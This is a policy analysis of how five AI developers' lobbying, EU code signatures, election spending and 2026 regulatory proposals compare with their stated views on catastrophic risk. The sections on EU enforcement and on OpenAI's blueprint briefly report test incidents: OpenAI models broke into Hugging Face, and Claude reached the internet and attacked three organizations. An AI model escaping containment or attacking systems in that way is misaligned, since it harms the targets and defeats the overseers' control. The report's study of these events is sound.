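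Investor pressure also doesn't explain OpenAI's side of the split very well. No sensible investor would leave a funding round over a $1 million fine. Investor pressure better explains OpenAI's position on the moratorium, which would have protected it from far heavier laws for ten years. OpenAI may also have fought a harmless law because it feared the next one. And it was about to adopt a corporate structure that made raising money easier, so it might have been thinking about its investors more than Anthropic was. These explanations are possible, but they make the effect of investor pressure depend on details filled in after the fact.

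A wish to wait for evidence is consistent with Anthropic's position but does not explain OpenAI's. A company that wants proof before strict rules should welcome a law that makes companies report what they find, even one that defines incidents as narrowly as SB 53 does. The governor's experts, in a passage quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, also found that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown within a few months, partly from the companies' own reports. OpenAI could point out that federal testing also produces evidence, but that testing is voluntary, so the public learns only what the company and the government choose to publish.

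Disagreement over policy instruments best explains Anthropic's behavior. In 2024 Anthropic asked for published plans, a ban on lying about them and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 included all three in 2025, and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI objected to state regulation itself, and it made the same objection to SB 53 as to the much more demanding SB 1047. That objection can be sincere, but a developer that thinks the federal government should regulate a catastrophic danger ought to want binding federal rules, and in March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal arrangement. Amodei, who also preferred federal rules, asked for mandatory ones.

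A growing difference in belief between their leaders could also explain why the two firms split. Altman sounded calmer about the risk in 2025, and Amodei did not. It is unclear, though, whether Altman's view changed because of the evidence or because OpenAI's interests had changed. Separate departments can't be the whole explanation, because Altman personally favored the moratorium.

OpenAI had a very popular consumer chatbot, which exposed it to state laws on children, deepfakes and many other subjects, while Anthropic sold mostly to other companies. Overriding state laws was therefore probably worth more to OpenAI for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. This could explain its support for the moratorium, but it is a weaker reason to seek an exemption specifically from frontier safety rules.

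Anthropic also had a reputation for safety to maintain, and endorsing SB 53 was good advertising. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* goes further and reads Amodei's opposition to the moratorium as an attempt to burden competitors. That explanation fits SB 53 poorly, because the law put its main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and left most start-ups alone. The advertising explanation is harder to dismiss, because a company that cared about safety and one that wanted to look safe would both have endorsed a law that was so easy to comply with.

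## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

OpenAI asked California to accept the European code in place of state rules when the code was a month old. The code gives AI developers a voluntary way to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers can sign its three chapters separately, so their choices give some idea of which duties they objected to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all three, xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any.

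### How the code relates to the Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began on August 2, 2025. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for every company that provides such a model. Article 55 adds safety duties for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk." These companies must address dangers including cyberattacks, AI that manipulates people, AI that escapes human control, and violations of fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The safety duties therefore cover other harms as well as catastrophes.

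The Act requires these companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code to provide that detail, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The transparency chapter includes a form on which developers record facts such as a model's training data and energy use. The copyright chapter sets out ways to meet the Act's requirement for a copyright policy. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, commits developers to a framework for finding and reducing systemic risks.

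Signatories to the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. It can still sign at any time, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

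### Lobbying before the Act passed

Three of the five firms had tried to narrow the Act while legislators were still writing it. Besides its white paper against the "high risk" label, OpenAI wanted models like GPT-4 exempted from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use, and it pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit liability, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google argued in 2022 and 2023 that the rules should apply to the businesses that put models to use. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. The institute found no lobbying on the Act by Anthropic or xAI, though this is weak evidence about xAI because Musk founded it only in 2023.

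The companies got part of what they wanted. The final Act does not automatically treat a general-purpose model as high risk. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the Act also excuses genuinely free and open models from some of the documentation. However, Article 55 puts safety duties on the developer of an advanced model regardless of how customers use it. OpenAI and Google had argued against this kind of duty.

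That argument is closer to a gap between belief and policy than the dispute over job descriptions and exam questions. If a model might help someone make a weapon or escape human control, the danger lies largely in the model, and a hospital or bank using it can do little to reduce that danger. Google was still resisting duties on model developers in the year Hassabis signed the extinction statement. OpenAI's case is less clear because most of its lobbying came earlier.

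### What the firms chose and what they said

OpenAI announced within days of the code's publication that it intended to sign, provided the EU's member states approved it. Most of its statement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, is about data centers, schools, start-up funding and government partnerships. The company complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe and said it was time to "flip the script." Near the end, it said signing reinforced safety measures it already had.

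Meta refused to sign the code on July 18. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Anthropic's reasons were consistent with its position on SB 53. It wanted companies to document how they identify and reduce risks, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it praised the code's flexibility. It also noted that the required safety frameworks would build on its own policy.

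Google signed but remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, particularly through departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. xAI announced on July 31 that it was signing only part of the code. It said that one part of the Act and the code promotes AI safety but that the rest was "profoundly detrimental to innovation," and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

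| Firm | Earlier lobbying on the Act | Choice on the code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Signed in full | No gap |
| OpenAI | Opposed strict duties on models not adapted for a specific use | Signed in full | No gap on the code; a doubtful one before |
| Google DeepMind | Google wanted duties to fall on businesses using models | Google signed in full, with objections | No gap on the code; a probable one in 2023 |
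| Meta | Sought exemptions for open-source systems | Refused | No gap, because its leaders did not accept the risk |
| xAI | None found | Signed the safety and security chapter only | No gap |

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and several small European developers. It still listed xAI for only one chapter and still did not list Meta.

### Acceptance or cheap compliance

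On this evidence, no firm had a gap between its risk warnings and its policy positions in the summer of 2025. That result is suspect because the Act was already law, whereas SB 1047 and SB 53 were bills that a company could hope to stop or weaken. A developer that disliked Article 55 would still have to comply with it to keep selling its most advanced models in Europe, and the code was the route to compliance that the Commission had said it would accept.

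Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If Anthropic had four quarters like its third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI sought an exemption from SB 53 but signed the European code, probably not because it found the European regime less burdensome. The European fines applied whether or not it signed, and signing probably lowered them.

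According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, the French developer Mistral and other European companies asked for the Act to be delayed by two years, but the Commission refused. Mistral then signed the code, so a firm can sign even if it would prefer that the duties did not yet exist. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are therefore weak evidence that they had come to like the Act, because firms that merely wanted the easiest way to comply would also have signed.

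Signing the code had some drawbacks for companies. It gave regulators a published standard to hold a company to, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But the standard may be hard to enforce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter that objects that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check.

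Anthropic signed the code even though its main objection to SB 1047 was to enforcement before any harm occurred, and the Commission can order corrective measures and impose fines at that stage. Anthropic may have become more comfortable with such powers, as its 2024 letter suggested it might within a few years, or it may have thought the objection pointless once the law had passed. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because Anthropic's statement did not discuss these powers and the company supported no American bill with similar ones that year.

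### xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

The two firms that did not sign the full code are more informative than those that did. xAI accepted the duties aimed at the danger Musk has warned about since 2014 and rejected the others. The obvious explanation is that it believes the risk is real and has ordinary commercial objections to rules about its data. A firm that only wanted the easiest route to compliance would probably have signed all three chapters, as Google did despite similar complaints about copyright, and one that disliked regulation in general would have had little reason to sign any.

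A more cynical explanation is that xAI signed the safety chapter because it was the easiest to sign. Rights holders have money at stake and will check whether a developer keeps its promises on copyright, but few outsiders can check how it assesses the risk of losing control of a model. xAI's poor record on precautions gives this explanation some support. Signing brought xAI's policy position into line with its stated beliefs, but its conduct still doesn't match them.

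Meta's refusal to sign fits its leaders' statements in 2025 that catastrophic risk was remote or exaggerated. The comparison with xAI suggests that this belief mattered, because both firms were behind the leaders, each was controlled by one man, and both disliked parts of the code. If Meta had objected only to the rules on documentation or copyright, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. The two firms had also differed over SB 1047, so belief seems to have some influence on policy even where a firm's conduct is poor. Their funding differed too, but xAI's need for outside capital should have made it more hostile to safety rules than Meta, and it was less hostile.

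Google is also a good comparison for Meta. Both companies can fund AI from their other businesses, have large lobbying operations, and had tried to narrow the Act, so these traits can't explain why Google signed the code and Meta didn't. Other possible explanations include the beliefs of their AI leaders and Meta's practice of letting anyone download its models. The second is now less convincing, because Meta has since kept its flagship model closed and still hasn't signed.

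Kaplan's argument has some merit. The code describes itself as guidance that helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones," as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss. But a code can spell out a vague duty in more detail than a court would have required, and a company that signs gives up some room to argue for a narrower reading. Meta may have wanted to keep that room, even if that meant more scrutiny.

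Meta does not object to every European code. In July 2026 it signed a separate one on labeling AI-generated content, five days before the corresponding duties took effect (PPC Land, 2026). Zuckerberg acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI the following month, and Meta could still sign only the safety chapter of the general-purpose code. Declining to sign a voluntary code is much milder than opposing the law behind it, but disbelief in the risk no longer explains Meta's choice as well as it did in 2025.

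### Different positions in Brussels and California

OpenAI and Google signed the code, but they opposed SB 1047 and supported overriding state laws. The collective action explanation relies on how broadly a law applies, and that cannot explain their different responses to the code and the bill. The Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including Chinese companies that have not signed the code, but SB 1047 was about equally broad for the five American firms.

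Disagreement over policy instruments better explains OpenAI's position. In California, OpenAI objected to states each regulating frontier AI, and a single code for the whole EU avoids that problem. The content of California's proposals can't have been the obstacle, because Lehane told Newsom that the EU code resembled much of what the state was considering.

The lobbying of 2022 and 2023 does not fit this account well, because the draft Act was already a single set of rules for the whole EU and OpenAI and Google still tried to narrow it. They may have objected to the "high risk" label and accepted the Act once legislators gave general-purpose models their own category. This is plausible for OpenAI, given its white paper, but less so for Google, which wanted duties to fall on other businesses and was still given duties of its own under Article 55. A simpler explanation, which fits more of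 what both firms did, is that they resisted the rules while lawmakers could still change them and complied once they became law.

Regulatory capture can explain the lobbying over the code but not the decisions to sign it. Google would have benefited from shifting duties onto its customers, which fits the lobbying. But the safety chapter that it signed adds duties only for a handful of the most advanced developers, not for small ones. Investor pressure doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which needed outside capital, signed, and so did Google, which didn't need it.

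### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU has delayed parts of the Act, but not the duties the code covers. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Meta welcomed the package and wanted further simplification, according to a record of an April 2026 meeting published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026). The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

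Within weeks, the Commission used the power to demand information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organizations after reaching the internet during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January.

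Both companies had signed the code in full, but signing does not give them immunity. The coming dispute may reveal more about their views than their signatures did, because the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the law extends to this. A company could have sound legal reasons to rely on the exemption. But if OpenAI or Anthropic argued that safety rules should not cover a model that escapes during testing, it would be opposing a binding rule on one of the dangers it warns about most.

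## Election spending and lobbying, 2025 to 2026

Signing the European code required little extra of companies, because the law behind it applied to them whether they signed or not. Election spending requires more of them and is harder to dismiss as evidence of their policy positions. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors put tens of millions of dollars into American politics, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides.

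### What money can and cannot show

Donating costs money, unlike signing an open letter, and the money has to go to a particular recipient. A committee that buys advertisements against a legislator has to choose which legislator to oppose, while an executive can call for sensible regulation without saying which bills he means. Much of the spending is also public. Super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

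A political donation can be a smaller sacrifice than it looks. Anthropic's best-known donation was $20 million, about two and a half hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An executive's personal donation is not a decision by his company, and a donor to a candidate who opposes AI laws may care more about the candidate's views on taxes and immigration.

The records are also incomplete because some nonprofits can spend on politics without naming their donors. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thinks direct spending on candidates is probably "the tip of the iceberg."

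Lobbying reports reveal little about a company's views. Federal law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects they raised, but not what they asked for, so Anthropic and OpenAI could list the same bill while seeking opposite outcomes.

### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking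 state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed some months later. Anthropic had given $20 million to its nonprofit arm by March 2026, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites a Reuters report of a $20 million donation in July, apparently a second one, and notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money, with no such condition as far as is known.

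Anthropic's condition probably makes less difference than it seems to. A nonprofit that can pay for its staff and policy campaigns with Anthropic's gift needs less of other donors' money for them, and can ask those donors to fund election spending instead.

Meta has super PACs of its own. Roy Austin, formerly its vice president of civil rights, writes that the company is spending "tens of millions of dollars" against candidates who favor reasonable AI regulation (Austin, 2026, *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*). Austin, a critic of the company, doesn't name the candidates or say how much each committee received. Super PACs on both sides have also spent on state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

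AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count that Stan takes from the writer Molly White's tracker. The side that wanted more regulation also had substantial funding. As of late October, Rouhandeh counted a little over $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from groups skeptical of it. His totals are lower than White's, presumably because he included fewer groups or stopped counting earlier.

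The Leading the Future network reports to the FEC, but some of its money is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything they spent on primaries that year.

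Spending $8.1 million to beat Bores would not repeal the RAISE Act, which was already law, though New York had greatly weakened it. But Congress could override the act, and Leading the Future wanted a Congress willing to do so. Bores's defeat would also warn legislators in other states what might happen to them if they wrote a similar bill.

Leading the Future kept Bores, an author of an AI law, out of Congress, but he came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and also lost. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." He has an interest in saying so, but Sledge also suggests that this one race may have persuaded the industry to become less conspicuous.

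If the network mainly aimed to frighten other legislators, the result in New York is a poor measure of its success. A better measure would be how many state legislators dropped or softened an AI bill after June, and whether they gave the network's money as a reason.

### The November elections

After the primaries, both networks spent much less. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. According to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), a network once touted as a "death star" for candidates opposed to AI was fading.

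A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modeled themselves. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. A similar figure from an AI network would deserve suspicion for the same reason.

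The table lists some of the races where the two main AI networks spent money, including the June primary. Most of the amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
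| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
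| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. Graham had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, so she had almost no record on AI. Rouhandeh thinks the industry backed her because it was desperate to keep allies in Congress, not because she was an outstanding champion of its cause. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website under that name. An outside group supporting Democrats then ran an advertisement claiming that data centers were bankrolling Graham's campaign. Republicans normally win the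 state easily, but a poll in late October had the candidates tied at 48%, and Andrews won.

The money gave Graham's opponents something to attack, but it is much harder to say whether she lost because of it, since 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans generally. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas, where White lists no AI spending, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000. Graham might have lost even without Leading the Future's backing.

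The result is even weaker evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk. Most voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote, but the question combined the two subjects. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece by two campaigners, describes voters worried about electricity bills, jobs and surveillance. Someone can vote against a data center for those reasons without having any view on whether AI might escape human control.

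### Federal lobbying, and what Google and Musk spent

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). At that rate it would spend about $24 million a year, roughly what the two AI networks spent on Bores alone. Meta also lobbies Congress on issues such as privacy and children's use of social media, so not all of the money went toward AI, let alone catastrophic risk.

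Gold also reports that the AI laboratories raised antitrust law. This could matter for pacing, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking that law. But a company could raise the subject to make such an agreement possible or to complain about a rival, and listing "antitrust" in a lobbying report doesn't show which.

Google's spending is less visible. Meta spent the most on federal lobbying in the same quarter, $5.9 million, so Google must have spent less than that. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, but the two companies disagreed about state laws in 2025, so Anthropic's political donations should not be counted as Google's.

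*This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk spent money on the midterms and that his pick in Texas lost. This spending is weak evidence of his views on AI, because he is involved in many political fights and SpaceX, which launches rockets for the government, has other reasons to want allies in office. His endorsement of SB 1047 cost him no money, but it is better evidence of his views on AI regulation because the bill dealt directly with that subject.

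### Whether Brockman's gift counts as OpenAI's position

OpenAI continued to warn about catastrophic risk while its president, Greg Brockman, paid for a campaign against state AI laws. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, and in May 2026 he said he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions. In June, OpenAI published a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

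Some OpenAI employees did not accept this and called the gift an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance.

By then Brockman had stopped giving. Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. About ten days after OpenAI's statement, he told staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the network had become "so much of a distraction for people here." Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from staff. So does the Guardrails Alliance, which has an interest in crediting people who agree with it.

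OpenAI's point about personal gifts is reasonable, since a company can't usually forbid its executives to take part in politics, and not every donation by a Google vice president should count as Google's policy. But Brockman is OpenAI's president and a co-founder, and OpenAI had itself pursued the network's main goal, overriding state laws, in 2025. OpenAI's statement that nobody else spoke for it also came some ten months after Leading the Future began, and by then, in June 2026, the association had become embarrassing.

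Brockman explained his second thoughts by writing that the network had become a distraction. Altman's reason, given in October, was that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treats this remark as an admission of failure. Neither reason is an objection to the network's goal, which would have been a stronger reason for an executive who thought the goal was wrong.

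It seems fairest to count a gift as a company's position only if the company paid for it, directed it or endorsed it. Brockman's gift therefore doesn't count as OpenAI's position, and Amodei's $1 million doesn't count as Anthropic's, but Anthropic's own gifts do. Brockman's gift is still good evidence of what one of OpenAI's most powerful people wanted. This rule is somewhat generous to OpenAI, but it makes little difference to the verdict on the company in 2025, which is based on what OpenAI itself asked governments to do.

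| Firm | What is known of its spending | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $20 million to a nonprofit that supports regulation; $1 million from Amodei | No gap |
| OpenAI | $25 million from Brockman to Leading the Future, which the company says doesn't represent it | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Google spent less than Meta on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 | Too little evidence |
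| Meta | Its own super PACs, with "tens of millions" by Austin's account; $5.9 million on lobbying in one quarter | No gap, because the spending matches its stated view |
| xAI | Musk backed candidates, for reasons that may have little to do with AI | Too little evidence |

### What the spending says about the explanations

Meta's case is the simplest, because paying to defeat candidates who favor restrictive rules fits what its leaders said both before Zuckerberg's August essay and in it. Austin wrote three days after the essay appeared, so much of the spending he describes must have come earlier. He objects that Zuckerberg calls for a balance of power while Meta spends heavily to stop elected officials from exercising any power over AI. This is a good criticism of the essay, because legislatures are one of the older ways of balancing power. But Zuckerberg also fears governments that have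 too much control over AI, so he could reply that he wants to limit their power as well. Whether that reply works depends on what the candidates Meta opposed wanted to do.

Anthropic paid for a campaign in favor of regulation both before and after its very large funding round in May 2026, so its investors either didn't object or didn't stop it. This spending is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of investor pressure, in which investors keep a company from supporting regulation.

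Investors do sometimes object to regulation, however, and Leading the Future is the best evidence. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, and its founders provided at least half of the network's initial funding. But investors who can buy their own advertisements have less need to pressure the companies they own. The firm's investment in xAI also did not stop Musk from endorsing SB 1047. A more careful version of the explanation would be that pressure depends on who the investors are. One could test this by checking whether a company's positions changed after a particular investor joined, or what the board said about a bill before the company took a side.

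Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors in 2026, yet Anthropic funded the campaign for regulation while OpenAI's president funded the campaign against it. Market position therefore explains little of the difference between them. It could explain what Meta did, since Meta was behind, but so could Meta's stated view.

Brockman's behavior fits motivated reasoning fairly well. He gave money to a cause that suited OpenAI when doing so did the company little harm, and stopped once his giving had begun to lose it goodwill among its own staff. But someone who simply believed in light regulation and was fond of his colleagues might have done the same. Another donation to a similar group after the controversy had passed would be more revealing.

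According to Vox, the AI industry's accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, accuse Anthropic of using its donations to pursue regulatory capture. The accusation doesn't fit well with the state laws Anthropic has defended, because they mostly exempt start-ups.

Anthropic could still hope that later laws will burden start-ups, and its gifts are almost no help in judging whether it does. A company worried about catastrophe and a company worried about competition from start-ups would both give money to people who favor regulation. So would a company that wanted good publicity, since $20 million is a modest advertising budget for a company of Anthropic's size. But the campaign opposed the policy of an administration that had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in early 2026, in a separate dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that only wanted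 good publicity might have chosen a less risky way to get it.

The bills that Public First's candidates write once in office, and what Anthropic says about those bills, would be better evidence. If a bill exempts small developers and Anthropic lobbies to remove the exemption, that would be evidence of regulatory capture. If Anthropic supports a rule that costs it more than it costs OpenAI, or one that could delay its best model without affecting start-ups, capture would be much less plausible. Internal documents about why Anthropic gave the money would be better still, but companies rarely publish those unless a court makes them.

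## Proposals for mandatory testing and audits in 2026

In June 2026, while the two super PAC networks were fighting over Alex Bores's primary, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans for federal regulation, eight days apart. Both plans would require testing of the most capable models. A year earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress only for a transparency standard, and OpenAI had proposed a voluntary arrangement.

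### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei explained his change of position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that a law written then might well have imposed useless paperwork and missed the main risks. He had seen this with Anthropic's own safety policy, where minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work. So Anthropic supported disclosure laws first, expecting them to produce evidence lawmakers could use to decide what to regulate.

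By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, and he wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI." His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the policy framework Anthropic released with his essay, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps not long after.

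Anthropic has stated more clearly than any other firm that stricter rules should wait for evidence of danger, and its record fits that position fairly well. It endorsed a disclosure law in 2025 and asked for stricter rules once a model had demonstrated a danger, without waiting for a disaster.

The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had said in advance what evidence would change its mind. Its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 gave only a rough date, two to three years away, and the essay came just under two years later. A date is easier to meet than a test because the firm decides for itself whether it has learned enough. Amodei's best-known prediction had been about biological weapons, which he still placed slightly in the future in June 2026. SB 1047 had already covered cyberattacks, so they were not a new worry. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its position on schedule,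 but the danger that prompted the change was not the one it had stressed most.

Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress takes to act. If so, a firm that asks for a law only after a danger appears will usually get it too late. He concedes that the first official steps are already "at least a year out of step" with the technology. His defense is that most policymakers and companies would not have listened earlier. Many wouldn't have, but California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic did not endorse it.

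### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. They would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, along with regular reports on their overall level of risk, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review.

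Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. Under it, the government could block or reverse a release and fine a company in proportion to its worldwide revenue. Either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could do the testing.

Anthropic had objected to SB 1047 mainly because it let the state act before any harm had occurred. A power to block a release would also let the government do this, and it is stronger than anything in SB 1047, which would have required California to go to court. Amodei still addressed part of that objection by limiting the power to the four dangers and asking for protection against political favoritism. The framework also allows policymakers to "begin with a lighter-touch approach," so the first law could be much weaker.

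### The other firms' plans

OpenAI published its proposal first, on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. It would also require developers to undergo yearly audits, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments." If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could still release the model.

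OpenAI wants the tests to leave room for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in frequent small steps. There is a reasonable case for this, since small steps reveal problems while they are still small, and a slow approval process would encourage larger, less frequent releases. The case is weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, whose first users could have done a great deal of damage.

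Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the OpenAI blueprint of the same title, points out that the strength of a test with a deadline and no power to block depends on the agency's staffing. The blueprint would override state laws on frontier safety once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place, but would make testing compulsory only after CAISI had built up its expertise. Khan worries that Congress could therefore override the state laws years before their replacement worked. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk," the term on which several of its duties depend.

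OpenAI's proposal would require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models." That wording became more important after the summer because it might not have covered the best-known incident of the year, in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

Even so, OpenAI's position had changed considerably. In its policy agenda a day later, OpenAI (2026) supported state efforts to align around SB 53, the law it had sought an exemption from ten months earlier. It had also finally named federal duties it was willing to accept.

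After a G7 meeting that summer, Altman also called in the Financial Times for an international forum, led by the United States, that would set standards, analyze risks and share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its leverage would come from access to the best models, so it would have the most influence over those who want to buy them, and it is less clear what it could do to a company that already has one.

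Google's plan, released on June 25, suggested a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* lists precedents including state bar associations and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits that FARO would verify "independent, voluntary." According to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, developers would certify themselves to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model, and established audit firms would check each year whether a company had followed its own process.

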